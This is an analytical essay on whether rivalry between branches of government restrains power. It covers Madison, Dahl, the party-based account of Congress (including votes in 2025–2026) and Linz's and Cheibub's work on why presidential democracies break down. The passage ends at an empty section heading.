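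Polyarchy depends on people accepting its eight conditions as norms, and on families, schools and other institutions teaching them. It also requires some citizens to be politically active. Dahl thinks Americans agree on enough basic values to rule out most extreme policies before politicians start arguing, so legislators dispute only what is left.

Dahl says that Madison's argument "exaggerates the importance" of checks by some officials on others, and that without social checks these would probably not prevent tyranny. With social checks in place, he doubts that *all* of the American checks are necessary, though some may be. The graduate-student notes in Wikisum's *Dahl* overstate this position by summing up his book as showing that institutional restraints don't matter.

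Carey calls it manifestly false that Madison underestimated social checks, because No. 10 is almost entirely about them. He is right about No. 10, but Madison uses social variety there mainly to stop majorities from forming. To restrain officials, Madison relies on elections and rival branches. Dahl argues that organised groups restrain officials too. They can publish what an official has done, fund his opponent or refuse to cooperate with him. One can accept Carey's distinction between the two kinds of tyranny and still think that Madison neglected this check on officials.

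*Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, an Oxford Handbook chapter, treats Madison and Dahl as closer than Dahl thought. It describes polyarchy as a way of ensuring that nobody has unchecked power, which was also Madison's aim, rather than as a way for the people to decide outcomes. Both men also expect competition to check power, but they differ over where it has to take place. It seems best to read Dahl as moving the idea that ambition can counteract ambition from the branches of government to elections and organised groups, rather than refuting it.

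Dahl read the surveys of his time as showing that support for democratic norms was strongest among the politically active minority and weakest among the inactive majority. He therefore worried, as Krouse documents, that a large rise in participation could bring in people with authoritarian leanings and erode the consensus on those norms. Critics accused him of defending rule by elites. His reading also weakens his account of what restrains rulers. If mainly politicians and activists hold these norms, citizens depend on the principles of much the same people whom Madison wanted to restrain by other means. Von der Muhll asks why a political elite would benefit from affirming democratic values rather than attacking them. Dahl's argument about the costs of suppression partly answers this question, but his appeal to consensus does not.

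### What evidence would decide it

Dahl writes that it is more plausible to suppose "the constitution has remained because our society is essentially democratic" than the reverse. One way to test this is to compare countries with similar constitutions but different societies, and countries with similar societies but different constitutions. Dahl's claim gains support if levels of freedom differ in the first comparison and are similar in the second.

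The United States had the same Constitution in 1850 and in 1861. Between those years, opinion about slavery hardened into two large and intensely opposed camps, and the separation of powers did not prevent a civil war. Dahl held that democratic procedures cannot cope with opinion divided in this way. Argentina is weaker evidence for his view. Its constitution of 1853 followed the American one closely, and the army overthrew an elected president in 1930, but Madison's branches were meant to stop one another, and nobody had claimed that they could stop an army.

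Jefferson's Virginia is evidence against Dahl's view. Virginians had many competing interests and long experience of elected assemblies, yet their legislature took over executive and judicial work. The obvious explanation is that the state constitution made other officials dependent on it. Dahl could reply that Virginia's citizens did not suffer tyranny as a result, so the answer depends partly on which outcome one measures. Constitutional design seems to directly affect which officials exercise which powers, but its effect on whether people lose their basic rights is harder to show.

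Two problems make any such test difficult. First, a constitution can shape the society that is supposed to sustain it, because people who grow up with regular elections and independent courts may come to regard them as normal. A consensus in favour of democracy could then be partly a result of the Constitution. Second, the reasoning may be circular if the survival of a democracy is the only evidence that its citizens agreed on democratic norms. Researchers would need to measure those attitudes before a leader tried to exceed his powers.

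Dahl (2015), in a reissue of *On Democracy*, suggests looking at countries that changed their institutions in response to demands for wider participation. That method can show which institutions people fought for, but it is less suited to finding out which ones later restrained their rulers. Dahl also takes a more moderate position on constitutions in this book. He argues that where social conditions are very favourable, democracy will probably survive under any reasonable constitution, and where they are very unfavourable, no constitution will save it. In between, the choice of constitution may decide whether democracy survives. Dahl concedes a good deal to Madison here, since many countries are in between.

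### Dahl's later writings on Madison

Dahl argued in 1956 that constitutional forms matter less than people think for preventing tyranny. In *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001), he argued that they matter a great deal for political equality, and that the American ones serve it badly. His complaints about the original document included its toleration of slavery, its failure to guarantee a right to vote, the indirect election of the president and the equal representation of states in the Senate. He also noted that most other long-standing democracies had chosen different arrangements.

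*Democracy's False Prophet*, a hostile 2002 review in The Mises Review, accused Dahl of endlessly repeating a "belief in unlimited democracy". The charge ignores polyarchy, whose guarantees of free expression and organisation limit what any majority may do. The reviewer's underlying worry is still reasonable. *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, an essay sympathetic to Madison, calls it a crucial question whether a system can protect rights without giving up majority rule, and finds that the modern critics have not explored it rigorously. Dahl's answer was that social conditions provide most of the protection, but that does little for a minority in a society that lacks those conditions.

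Dahl returned to Madison in the 2005 article and in an afterword to the fiftieth-anniversary edition of the *Preface*, where he reconsidered the theory in light of later research. The article portrays Madison as less fearful of majorities than the *Preface* does. As he gained experience of the new government, Madison came to see a minority as the greatest threat to the republic. He also thought that majorities would be less dangerous to property if many people owned it, and that majorities must be allowed to prevail in a republic. *Madisonian Separation of Powers* similarly warns against treating Madison's early writings as his final views, and interprets his separation of powers as a process for rearranging authority in light of experience.

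Dahl stood by his criticism. In addition to criticizing the three-fifths clause, he objected that Madison's idea of basic rights left out women, African Americans and American Indians, who together made up more than half the adult population. He also held that later experience contradicts Madison's conjecture that a larger republic suffers less from faction. This last objection applies to the social half of Madison's theory, which Carey had defended. It does not undermine polyarchy in the same way, because a country can have many independent groups without being large, and a large country can still split into two hostile camps.

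Madison's other change of mind bears directly on rivalry between the branches. He decided that the majority had to organise its own political party to protect its rights against a minority faction. He and Jefferson built one in the 1790s, and by the end of 1801 it held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

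## The party case: legislators defend their party before their branch

Once a single party could hold the presidency and both chambers, a legislator who defended Congress against the president might be attacking his own party's leader. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Harvard Law Review, June 2006), law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that officials compete mainly as members of parties. On their account, Congress resists a president when the opposing party controls it, but this resistance may all but disappear under unified government.

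### What a legislator gains from a stronger legislature

A year earlier, in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), Levinson had questioned an assumption judges and scholars often make, that each part of government tries to enlarge its own power much as a firm tries to enlarge its profits. He asked which people would benefit. Politicians want to win re-election and to see policies they believe in adopted. A more powerful institution helps them only if voters reward them for it, and voters mostly care about policies and results.

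If the House of Representatives won back some decision over tariffs from the president, all 435 members would gain, including those who had stayed out of the fight. The member who led the fight against a president of his own party would take most of the political damage himself, perhaps by facing a challenger in the next primary. If he liked the president's tariffs, success might even leave him with a policy he liked less. Some powers are also unpleasant to hold, because whoever decides can be blamed.

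Madison wanted to tie the official's interest to the rights of his office, but the Constitution gives individual legislators little reason to see their own interests as tied to the powers of Congress. A president holds the whole office alone and personally enjoys any power it gains, so an ambitious president may face a legislature in which hardly anyone has the same stake in resisting. This resembles Vermeule's imagined contest between a power-hungry president and rivals who give way, except that here the rivals give way out of self-interest.

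Party loyalty has a more direct reward. In *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, Drutman (2018) points out that the president is the only politician who runs nationally, and so defines what his party stands for in voters' minds. Members of his party in Congress depend on that reputation, so they have a strong interest in going easy on him, while members of the other party have an equally strong interest in being tough.

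### What the two accounts predict

| Situation | Madison's account | Party account |
|---|---|---|
| Unified government, and the president encroaches on Congress | Congress resists, with help from members of his party | His party lets it pass; the opposition objects but lacks the votes |
| Divided government, and the president encroaches on Congress | Congress resists, with members of both parties taking part | The opposition resists and his own party defends him |
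| The presidency passes to the other party | Legislators keep their view of what presidents may do | Legislators of the two parties swap views |

Both accounts predict conflict between Congress and the president under divided government, so such conflict cannot show whether legislators are defending their party or their branch. Better evidence comes from what Congress does under unified government and how the president's own party votes. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* argues that Joe Biden could reasonably see presidential power differently as president than he had as a senator, because his new office had other responsibilities, but that a senator who stays in the Senate and changes his view when a new party takes the White House is following his party.

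A president and a Congress of the same party usually want similar policies, so Congress may stay quiet because it has less to complain about. Party loyalty shows most clearly when legislators do nothing even though they dislike what the president is doing or he takes a power that is plainly theirs.

### Mayhew's finding that party control makes little difference

The best-known evidence against the party account predates it. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the Yale political scientist David Mayhew listed 267 important laws passed by Congress from 1946 to 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and later judgements by policy specialists. Congress passed slightly more of them under unified government, an average of 12.8 per two-year term, than under divided government, when the average was 11.7.

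Mayhew also counted 31 prominent investigations. He included an investigation if the New York Times carried a committee's charges of misbehaviour against the executive, or the executive's response, on its front page on at least 20 days. Such investigations were about as likely under unified government as under divided government. Mayhew argued that members who want re-election or higher office gain from passing laws and exposing scandals whoever is president, and that American parties were too loose to stop them.

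Smith (1992), in *Book Review*, accepts Mayhew's count of laws but objects that it has no baseline. Mayhew counted what passed but not what failed, so he could not say whether proposals died more often under divided government. He also treated all important laws as equal, regardless of content. Smith points to presidential vetoes as a sign that content differs under divided government. From 1961 to 1988, vetoes averaged 22.9 per Congress under divided government and 13.7 under unified government. Presidents whose party controlled both chambers also won at least 75% of the congressional votes on which they took a clear position, while Ronald Reagan and Gerald Ford, under divided government, won about 60%.

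Smith admits that these figures include many minor matters. They also give Madison's argument some support, since a president who vetoes more than 13 bills from a Congress run by his own party is defending his office, or at least his opinions. But how often presidents use the veto clearly varies with party control.

Divided government also has a modest effect on lawmaking over a longer historical record. Researchers interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns* found about three fewer significant acts per Congress under divided government. The gap was about one act before 1900 and four afterwards. Party control still explained little of the variation in the number of acts, which depended more on broad trends over time. The effect also depends on which laws count as important. By one estimate, divided government cuts the output of landmark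 laws by about 30% but has no real effect on the tier below.

Counting laws is an indirect test of whether Congress resists encroachment, since a Congress can pass a dozen major laws while the president ignores its decisions on war or spending. Investigations are a more direct test.

### Who investigates whom

The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler set out to list every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014. They report in Good Authority that committees spent nearly 12,000 days on investigative hearings in that time. Committees consistently investigated more when the other party held the White House, and the gap was widest when the parties were far apart.

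The years from 1937 to 1980 were unusual because conservative Southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, so a committee chairman might disagree sharply with a president of his own party. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both Democrats, led hostile inquiries into agencies created under Franklin Roosevelt, a fellow Democrat. J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led hostile inquiries into Lyndon Johnson's Vietnam policy. Before 1937, and again as the parties moved apart after 1980, the president's allies in Congress routinely ignored calls for serious investigations.

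This explains much of the conflict with Mayhew, because most of his period falls in those unusual decades. The two measures also differ. Mayhew gave short and long scandals the same weight, and his threshold of 20 front-page days selected cases that, as Smith suspected, Congress might find irresistible under any party. Kriner and Schickler counted days of hearings, including those that few newspapers covered. Mayhew's result seems sound for major scandals when parties were loose, but it is a poor guide to ordinary investigations now.

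Other work supports the later finding, with qualifications. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) reports that David Parker and Matthew Dull studied investigations from 1947 to 2004 and found more and longer ones under divided government in the House but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less. Parker and Dull's *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), which covers House committees over the same years, found fewer investigations by "distributive" committees, which mainly hand out benefits to particular districts. That fits the worry that Madison overlooked bargaining, since a member who relies on an agency for projects at home has a reason not to investigate it.

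Oversight sometimes surges under unified government, but this gives Madison little support when its target is the previous president. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) find such surges in the first session after divided government ends, when committees review decisions made under the previous president so that they can overturn them. The Congress of 2021 and 2022 behaved similarly. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* shows that much of their oversight concerned the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump was still president. A simple count of hearings would therefore overstate how much that Congress restrained President Biden.

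More investigations are not necessarily better ones. In a 2016 Brookings paper, Paul Light assessed what he considered the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012. He found that divided government neither ruined investigations nor accounted for most of the bad ones, and that other factors better predicted an investigation's quality and effect.

### Whether investigations restrain a president

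Although a hearing cannot order a president to do anything, Kriner and Schickler (2014) argue in *Investigating the President* that it can weaken him by lowering his public approval, which makes it harder for him to get his way. They identified 3,507 hearings from 1953 to 2006 that contained a specific allegation of misconduct, and found that the president's approval rating fell as the number of hearing days per month increased. Another 9,761 oversight hearings without such allegations had no effect on approval.

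Because unpopular presidents attract investigations, Kriner and Schickler had to separate cause from effect. They used the number of days Congress was in session, which affects how many hearings it can hold but should not change what people think of the president. That assumption is open to some doubt, since a sitting Congress can also embarrass a president by rejecting his bills. Kriner and Schickler's survey experiment offers separate support, because people gave more weight to a charge of misconduct when a congressional committee made it than when the same charge had no congressional source.

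Kriner and Schickler also partly defend Madison's idea of ambition. A member who leads an investigation gets publicity for himself, and in the process Congress gains some influence over the president. This reduces the problem Levinson identified, in which one member bears the burden and everyone benefits. Under divided government the member's party gains too, so personal, party and institutional interests all favour an investigation, but under unified government the party's interest is against it.

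### War and delegation

Congress sometimes restrains a president before anyone holds a hearing or a vote. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse, in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), counted American uses of military force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. Presidents undertook major operations more often when their party was large and united in Congress. Party strength made no difference to how often they undertook minor ones.

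A president may reasonably expect the opposition to hurt him politically if a war runs long. Kriner and Schickler note that, in earlier research, media coverage of congressional criticism was among the best predictors of how much approval a president gained from military action. Howell and Pevehouse's results suggest that Congress restrains presidents more than its formal votes on war indicate, but that this restraint also depends on party. Major operations are fairly rare, though, so a few decisions could influence the pattern.

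For *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran coded 257 important laws, based largely on Mayhew's list and extended to 1992, to measure how much power Congress gives away. They calculated the share of each law's main provisions that left decisions to the executive, then reduced the score for restrictions such as deadlines, reporting duties and legislative vetoes. Congress gave the executive less discretion under divided government. This answers Smith's complaint about content, because similar numbers of laws can leave the president with very different amounts of power. On Madison's account, Congress should guard its authority in much the same way whoever is president.

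### Watergate and the votes to impeach and convict

Drutman calls the separation of powers "a dead letter without divided government". He lists Watergate, the Senate's 1975 inquiry into the intelligence agencies and the Iran-Contra hearings of the 1980s, all of which took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. But divided government was also the norm in those decades. In *President v. Congress*, Lowi (1997) counts 32 divided years out of 52 between 1946 and 1998. Three events placed at random in those years would all fall under divided government almost a quarter of the time. Fulbright's hearings are also a counterexample, so Drutman's phrase is too strong for the middle of the twentieth century.

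Watergate supports the party account less well than its place on his list implies. Democrats had an obvious motive to investigate President Richard Nixon, but Republicans helped. The Senate voted 77 to 0 in February 1973 to set up its investigating committee. In July 1974, six of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee supported the first article of impeachment, which passed 27 to 11. When a tape released on 5 August showed Nixon approving a plan to obstruct the FBI, the committee's remaining Republicans said they would vote to impeach him too. Nixon resigned on 9 August.

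The parties were less unified then, and by August Nixon was a burden to Republicans who faced voters in November. Their change of heart is therefore consistent with electoral self-interest. It still shows that clear evidence can make loyalty to a president more politically damaging than opposing him.

Few Republicans opposed Trump in comparable circumstances. None voted for either article when the House impeached him in December 2019. At the trial in February 2020, Senator Mitt Romney was the only Republican to vote to convict, and he did so on only one of the two charges. The second impeachment followed the attack of 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. The attack threatened legislators in their official role about as directly as anything could. Ten House Republicans, fewer than one in twenty, voted to impeach, and seven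 of the 50 Republican senators voted to convict. The 57 votes to convict were ten short of the required two-thirds.

Some senators who voted to acquit said that the Senate could not try a president who had already left office, so not every such vote was a judgement on his conduct. But the later careers of the ten House members show the political risk of defection. Four retired at the next election, four lost their party's primaries, and two returned to Congress. The House committee set up to investigate the attack had only two Republican members, and Brookings' *Amid polarization, bipartisan oversight still exists in Congress* notes that Democrats had named both. The same article finds that the parties still cooperate on less prominent oversight.

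### Congress under unified Republican control in 2025 and 2026

Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate from January 2025, with a Senate majority of 53 to 47. Trump soon claimed authority over war, tariffs and spending, which the Constitution gives largely to Congress. The table shows how many Republicans voted against his position in some of the main recorded votes.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result | Republicans against Trump's position |
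|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Senate | End the emergency behind tariffs on Canada | Passed 51–48 | 4 |
| 30 April 2025 | Senate | End the emergency behind worldwide tariffs | Failed 49–49 | 3 |
| 27 June 2025 | Senate | Take up a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran | Failed 47–53 | 1 |
| 17 July 2025 | Senate | Cancel $9 billion of approved spending, as Trump had asked | Passed 51–48 | 2 |
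| 30 October 2025 | Senate | End the emergency behind worldwide tariffs | Passed 51–47 | 4 |
| 11 February 2026 | House | End the emergency behind tariffs on Canada | Passed 219–211 | 6 |
| 4 March 2026 | Senate | Take up a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran | Failed 47–53 | 1 |
| 5 March 2026 | House | End unauthorised hostilities with Iran | Failed 212–219 | 2 |

The June 2025 vote on Iran came days after American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the March 2026 votes came within a week of the start of a much larger campaign. Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican senator to support either resolution. In February 2020, when Trump was also president and Republicans held the same 53 to 47 majority, eight Republican senators voted for a similar resolution on Iran. It passed 55 to 45, and Trump vetoed it. Seven of the eight were still in the Senate in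 June 2025, but only Paul voted for that year's resolution.

They could point to different circumstances, since a ceasefire was already in place by the June vote. The comparison is still awkward for Madison's account, because these senators held the same office, with the same constitutional claim over war, and six of them had stopped defending it. It also shows that party control of the chambers is too crude a measure by itself. Republicans ran the Senate both times, but Trump had a much firmer hold on his party by 2025.

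Tariffs drew more opposition. The Senate voted several times to end the emergencies on which Trump had based them, but the House did not take up these resolutions in 2025. Its Republican majority had adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days for forcing a vote, so that members would not have to use a power of their own. The House voted on the Canadian tariffs only after three Republicans helped defeat an attempt to extend the block on such votes in February 2026. Even then, Congress would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. The Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs nine days after the House vote.

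Some of the dissenters may have been defending Congress. Others had more ordinary reasons, such as representing states or districts that traded heavily with Canada. Senator Mitch McConnell and Representative Don Bacon, who both voted against the Canadian tariffs, were not seeking re-election, so the party had less power to punish them. These circumstances don't make the votes insincere, but they fit Levinson's claim that legislators respond more to constituents and careers than to their institution's standing.

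In the spending case, Congress first gave Trump what he wanted by lawful means. In July 2025 it voted to cancel money it had already approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting, and only two Republican senators opposed the measure. In late August he asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid and withheld the money while the request was pending. The money would expire on 30 September, so Congress could lose control of it by doing nothing. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's spending committee, called the manoeuvre a clear violation of the law. Neither chamber voted on the request before the deadline.

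Collins's protest resembles an example that the law professor Cass Sunstein gave when Levinson and Pildes's article first circulated. In NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, he praises the article but suggests that it may overstate its case in places, because the Republican senator Arlen Specter had tried to protect congressional power under President George W. Bush. He adds that Specter had little success. A few legislators with the motive Madison relied on can object, but they cannot act for a chamber whose majority does not share it.

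### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take their seats in January 2027. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), they gained seven Senate seats from Republicans and plan inquiries into the independence of the Justice Department and the business interests of Trump and his family. Trump said before the vote that if he lost Congress, he would become "Mr. Veto" and then probably make deals.

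The party account predicts a sharp rise in investigations of the president, narrower grants of power to the executive, and Republican votes against most attempts to restrain him. If Parker and Dull are right, his approval rating, which NPR puts below 40%, should encourage investigators further, and investigations should increase more in the House than in the Senate. Mayhew's findings suggest that the number of major scandals and laws will change less than either party expects. Democrats remain far short of the two-thirds they would need to override vetoes or convict a president on their own, so the formal results may be modest.

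Madison's account also predicts resistance, but from both parties. It would gain support if a substantial number of Republicans voted to protect Congress's control over war or spending. Those votes would be ambiguous evidence, however, because Trump is unpopular and cannot constitutionally win another term, so Republicans may break with him to save their own seats. Stronger evidence would be Democrats passing limits that would bind a president of their own party, then enforcing them once such a president took office. None of these results can be observed yet, and the last may take years.

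### Whether party rivalry is Madison's mechanism with different rivals

The legal scholar Josh Chafetz disputes that Congress has become helpless. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review of his book *Congress's Constitution* (2017), explains his view that formal rules settle little about how much power each branch has, and that officials gain authority by making claims in public, arguing for them and building on past practice. Congress can still withhold money, hold people in contempt, discipline its members and set its own procedures, and he argues that nothing in the Constitution forces it into a secondary role.

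Congress does sometimes use its powers against a president under unified government, which is an exception to the party account. In July 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, Congress passed sanctions on Russia that restricted Trump's ability to lift them. The votes were 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate, margins large enough to override a veto, and Trump signed the bill while complaining about it. But Chafetz writes mainly about what Congress could do, while Levinson and Pildes ask why its members so often choose not to do it. The House's rule about calendar days shows that a majority can use its control over procedure to avoid a confrontation as well as to start one.

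Another reply is that parties do what Madison wanted by other means. Ambitious politicians still counteract one another, and they still need separate offices to do so. Lowi goes further and argues that parties saved the separation of powers. In the early republic, members of Congress chose the presidential candidates, and everyone expected the House to decide most close elections, so presidents depended on the legislature much as Virginia's governors had. In the 1830s, party conventions and pledged electors gave the president a popular following of his own. The parties were trying to win elections, not protect the Constitution, and Madison would have expected a good mechanism to work that way.

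Party rivalry has two weaknesses as a replacement for rivalry between the branches. Madison wanted a check that operated all the time, but party rivalry divides the branches only when voters split control between the parties. Also, a senator who cares about the Senate wants to keep power away from every president, whereas an opposition party hopes to win the presidency itself. The party therefore has good reason to attack the current president but much less reason to weaken the office permanently. This may help explain why presidential power has outgrown Congress even as divided government has become more common, a puzzle Elinson raises in *The Merits of Faction*.

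Rival parties may also settle for sharing power instead of competing for it. Lowi thought this had happened by the 1990s, when each party could count on holding one branch. He compared them to two firms that dominate a market and avoid real competition without conspiring. He was too confident that divided government would last, since unified government returned repeatedly after 2000. But the danger is the same as in Persson and colleagues' budget model when the two officials collude.

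Levinson and Pildes propose giving the minority party its own tools of oversight, so that legislators with a motive to investigate always have the means. This remedy does not require legislators to become more loyal to Congress. Germany's Basic Law contains a version of it, obliging the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. In the United States, the majority would have to grant such a right to its opponents, and it has little reason to do so unless it expects to be in the minority soon.

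## Linz's case: presidential systems pit rivals against each other and break down

American parties give the branches of government a reason to fight whenever different parties control them. Juan Linz, a Yale political scientist who had studied the collapse of democracies in Europe and Latin America, thought that such fights had helped to destroy many presidential democracies. He circulated his argument in 1985 and published a short version, "The Perils of Presidentialism", in 1990. If he is right, Madison's design has a serious flaw, because the rivalry meant to protect a constitution can also destroy it.

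### How rivalry becomes dangerous

In a presidential system, voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people. Linz saw no democratic principle that could settle whose claim is better when the two disagree. The problem hardly arises in a parliamentary system, where the executive's right to govern depends on the legislature's support.

Fixed terms then keep the opponents in place. A parliamentary system can end a stalemate with a new prime minister or, in many countries, an early election. A president who has lost the legislature's support normally stays until the term ends, and so do the legislators. Linz also thought presidential elections raise the stakes, since one person wins the whole executive for years and the losers get no share of it, however close the vote.

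Chile shows how these features can combine. Salvador Allende, a Socialist, came first in the 1970 presidential election with under 37% of the vote, and Congress confirmed him. His term was six years, but his opponents held a majority in Congress. In March 1973 they won about 55% of the vote in congressional elections, but they needed two-thirds of the Senate to remove him. In August the lower house voted 81 to 47 to accuse his government of breaking the constitution. The army seized power on 11 September.

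In a parliamentary system, a majority could have dismissed Allende with a single vote, though it more probably would have made him share the cabinet from the beginning. The coup also had causes outside the constitution, including inflation of several hundred per cent a year and years of covert US support for his opponents.

Madison expected branches that could not overrule each other to restrain each other. He said little about what happens when one of them seeks help outside the constitution. For example, an official may defend his office by turning to the army if he thinks it will help him more than a veto.

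Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, objected that Linz relied too heavily on Latin America. Parliamentary governments had failed across Africa and Asia after independence, often because one ethnic or regional party won control and shut out the rest. Nigeria adopted a presidency in 1979 partly to prevent this, and required the winner to get at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. Linz (1990) answered Horowitz and other critics in *The Virtues of Parliamentarism*. He argues that presidential systems are more likely to break down, so one parliamentary failure in Nigeria does not refute him, but such failures count against his argument if they are common.

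The political scientists Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart, in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, agree with much of Linz's case but reject his claim that presidential systems are more winner-takes-all than parliamentary ones. A British party can win full control of the government with well under half the vote, whereas a party that loses a presidential election may still control the legislature. This objection seems right for Britain, but it is weaker for parliamentary systems with proportional representation, where parties usually have to form coalitions.

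### Ackerman's alternative

Ackerman (2000), in *The New Separation of Powers*, uses "Linzian nightmare" for the breakdown Linz describes, one of three possible outcomes when different parties control the presidency and the legislature. The two sides may instead bargain, because neither wants voters to blame it for a stalemate. Ackerman calls this the "Madisonian hope" and grants that the bargain may suit more citizens than one party's programme would. By 2000, France had managed something like it in three periods when a president shared power with a prime minister from the opposing side.

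Ackerman's remaining possibility is a "crisis in governability", in which the constitution survives but the president starts to govern without the legislature. The president issues a decree on a pressing matter, often beyond his legal powers. Legislators let it stand because it spares them responsibility for a hard decision. The next president cites the precedent and goes further. Ackerman saw this cycle in Argentina and Brazil, and a milder form in the United States. The president encroaches on the legislature with its cooperation, as Levinson's account of legislators' incentives would predict.

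He thinks the problem remains even under unified government. A party that has waited years to control every branch knows it may lose one within two years, so it has reason to pass laws that are hard to repeal and make a strong symbolic statement, even if they work less well in practice. A British government expects the next majority to be able to undo its laws, so it has more reason to produce results that voters will notice.

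Ackerman proposes "constrained parliamentarianism", in which other bodies limit what the elected chamber and its cabinet can do. The basic version has a written constitution, a bill of rights, a constitutional court and usually a weaker second chamber. He finds versions of it in Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Canada, South Africa and elsewhere. The Americans who drafted Japan's post-war constitution did not propose an elected president. Germany's drafters had a particular reason to avoid a strong one, since the directly elected president of the Weimar Republic had appointed Hitler as chancellor.

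He would add a separate body to investigate corruption and another to supervise regulators. Lasting constitutional principles would have to win a series of referendums held years apart, so that a government could not turn a brief surge of popularity into permanent law.

This plan keeps the idea of separate powers but removes the contest between two bodies that both want to govern. A constitutional court can strike down the prime minister's law, but its judges are not trying to take the prime minister's job. They therefore have less to gain from a fight and may have less personal reason to start one, so the plan relies more than Madison's on professional duty and pride in the institution.

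Ackerman does not want Americans to abandon their own system, which he thinks has worked well enough at home. He objects to exporting it.

### Three kinds of failure

Writers on both sides often speak of presidential systems "failing" without saying how. The word can mean at least three different outcomes, and rivalry between the branches affects them differently.

| Outcome | What happens | Likely effect of rivalry between branches | Example |
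|---|---|---|---|
| Policy deadlock | The branches cannot agree to change a law or pass a budget | Makes it more likely | The American government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 |
| Military coup | Officers overthrow the elected government | Can make it more likely, if either side turns to the army | Chile, 1973 |
| Executive takeover | An elected leader dismantles the limits on the office | Makes it harder, but can give the leader an excuse | Hungary after 2010 |

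Strong separate branches may prevent a takeover but also cause frequent deadlock. A parliamentary system with a disciplined majority rarely deadlocks, but its prime minister meets little resistance inside parliament if he decides to change the rules.

The outcomes can also overlap. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, whose party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house, closed Congress with the army's support. Although soldiers carried it out, this was a takeover because the elected president gained the power. Fujimori justified it by blaming Congress for obstruction, much as Linz feared. South Korea's president also sent troops against an opposition-controlled legislature in 2024, but he failed.

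### How long democracies last

Ackerman says that about thirty countries, mostly in Latin America, adopted American-style constitutions and every one of them broke down at least once. This shows little unless presidential systems are compared with parliamentary ones, and Ackerman also quotes three counts that compare the two.

| Count | Cases | Parliamentary | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred Stepan and Cindy Skach | 93 countries that became independent between 1945 and 1979 | 15 of 41 were democracies throughout 1980–89 | None of 52 |
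| Robert Dahl | 53 countries outside the club of rich democracies that introduced democratic institutions between 1973 and 1989 | In 17 of 28, they lasted ten years or more | 5 of 25 (presidential) |
| José Antonio Cheibub | Democracies between 1950 and 1990 | 1.38% risk of breakdown each year | 4.77% (presidential) |

Stepan and Skach's 52 countries are a poor test of presidential democracy, because 13 of them were ruling monarchies. Cheibub's estimates are more useful, and imply that a parliamentary democracy can be expected to last 73 years and a presidential one 21. If the yearly risk of breakdown stayed constant for each type, about 39% of presidential democracies would fail within ten years, compared with 13% of parliamentary ones.

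Cheibub had worked on such data with Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez and Fernando Limongi. Their *Democracy and Development* (2000) classified 141 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from 1950 to 1990, then estimated what made a change of regime more likely. Income had a very large effect. No democracy in their data fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, when income per person there was $6,055 in 1985 prices. But parliamentary democracies lasted longer than presidential ones even after adjusting for income, so the gap was not simply due to rich countries preferring parliaments.

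Another difference between the countries could still explain it. Suppose that under any constitution, a democracy has a 45% chance of breaking down within ten years if the army has ruled the country before, and a 5% chance if it has not. Suppose also that most countries with a history of military rule happen to have presidential systems. The numbers below are invented.

| | History of military rule | No such history | Breakdowns |
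|---|---|---|---|
| 100 presidential democracies | 85 countries, 38 breakdowns | 15 countries, 1 breakdown | 39 |
| 100 parliamentary democracies | 20 countries, 9 breakdowns | 80 countries, 4 breakdowns | 13 |

In this example, the constitution has no effect on whether a democracy breaks down, yet presidential democracies break down three times as often as parliamentary ones, the same ratio as in Cheibub's estimates. A researcher who compared only countries with the same history would find no difference between the two systems.

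Cheibub made this kind of comparison in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), using data from 1946 to 2002. He found that democracies that follow military dictatorships are fragile under either system, and that presidential democracies follow military dictatorships much more often. Once he took this into account, the system of government no longer had a clear effect on whether a democracy survived. He concluded that presidential systems tend to exist in countries where any democracy would struggle.

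Defenders of Linz can reasonably reply that many Latin American countries had presidents long before their armies took power. If conflict between a president and a congress helped cause an earlier coup, the country's military history is partly a result of presidentialism, and adjusting for that history hides some of the damage. Cheibub's finding is good evidence against the simple comparison of survival rates, but weaker evidence that presidentialism never did any harm.

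Mainwaring and Shugart had also suspected that geography and history made parliamentary systems look more stable than they were. Many of the lasting parliamentary democracies were rich, very small or former British colonies, and there were few presidential democracies of these kinds to compare them with. They think a presidential system is more likely to be stable if the president has limited lawmaking powers, few parties hold seats in the legislature, and those parties are disciplined. Ackerman similarly thinks the most dangerous combination is an elected president with a congress chosen by proportional representation, which tends to produce many parties.

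These conditions help a president find a majority and avoid deadlock, but two of them can also make a takeover easier. A president whose disciplined party wins most of the seats faces few opponents in the legislature and can punish allies who resist. Limited lawmaking powers do not carry the same risk.

### Whether deadlock causes breakdown

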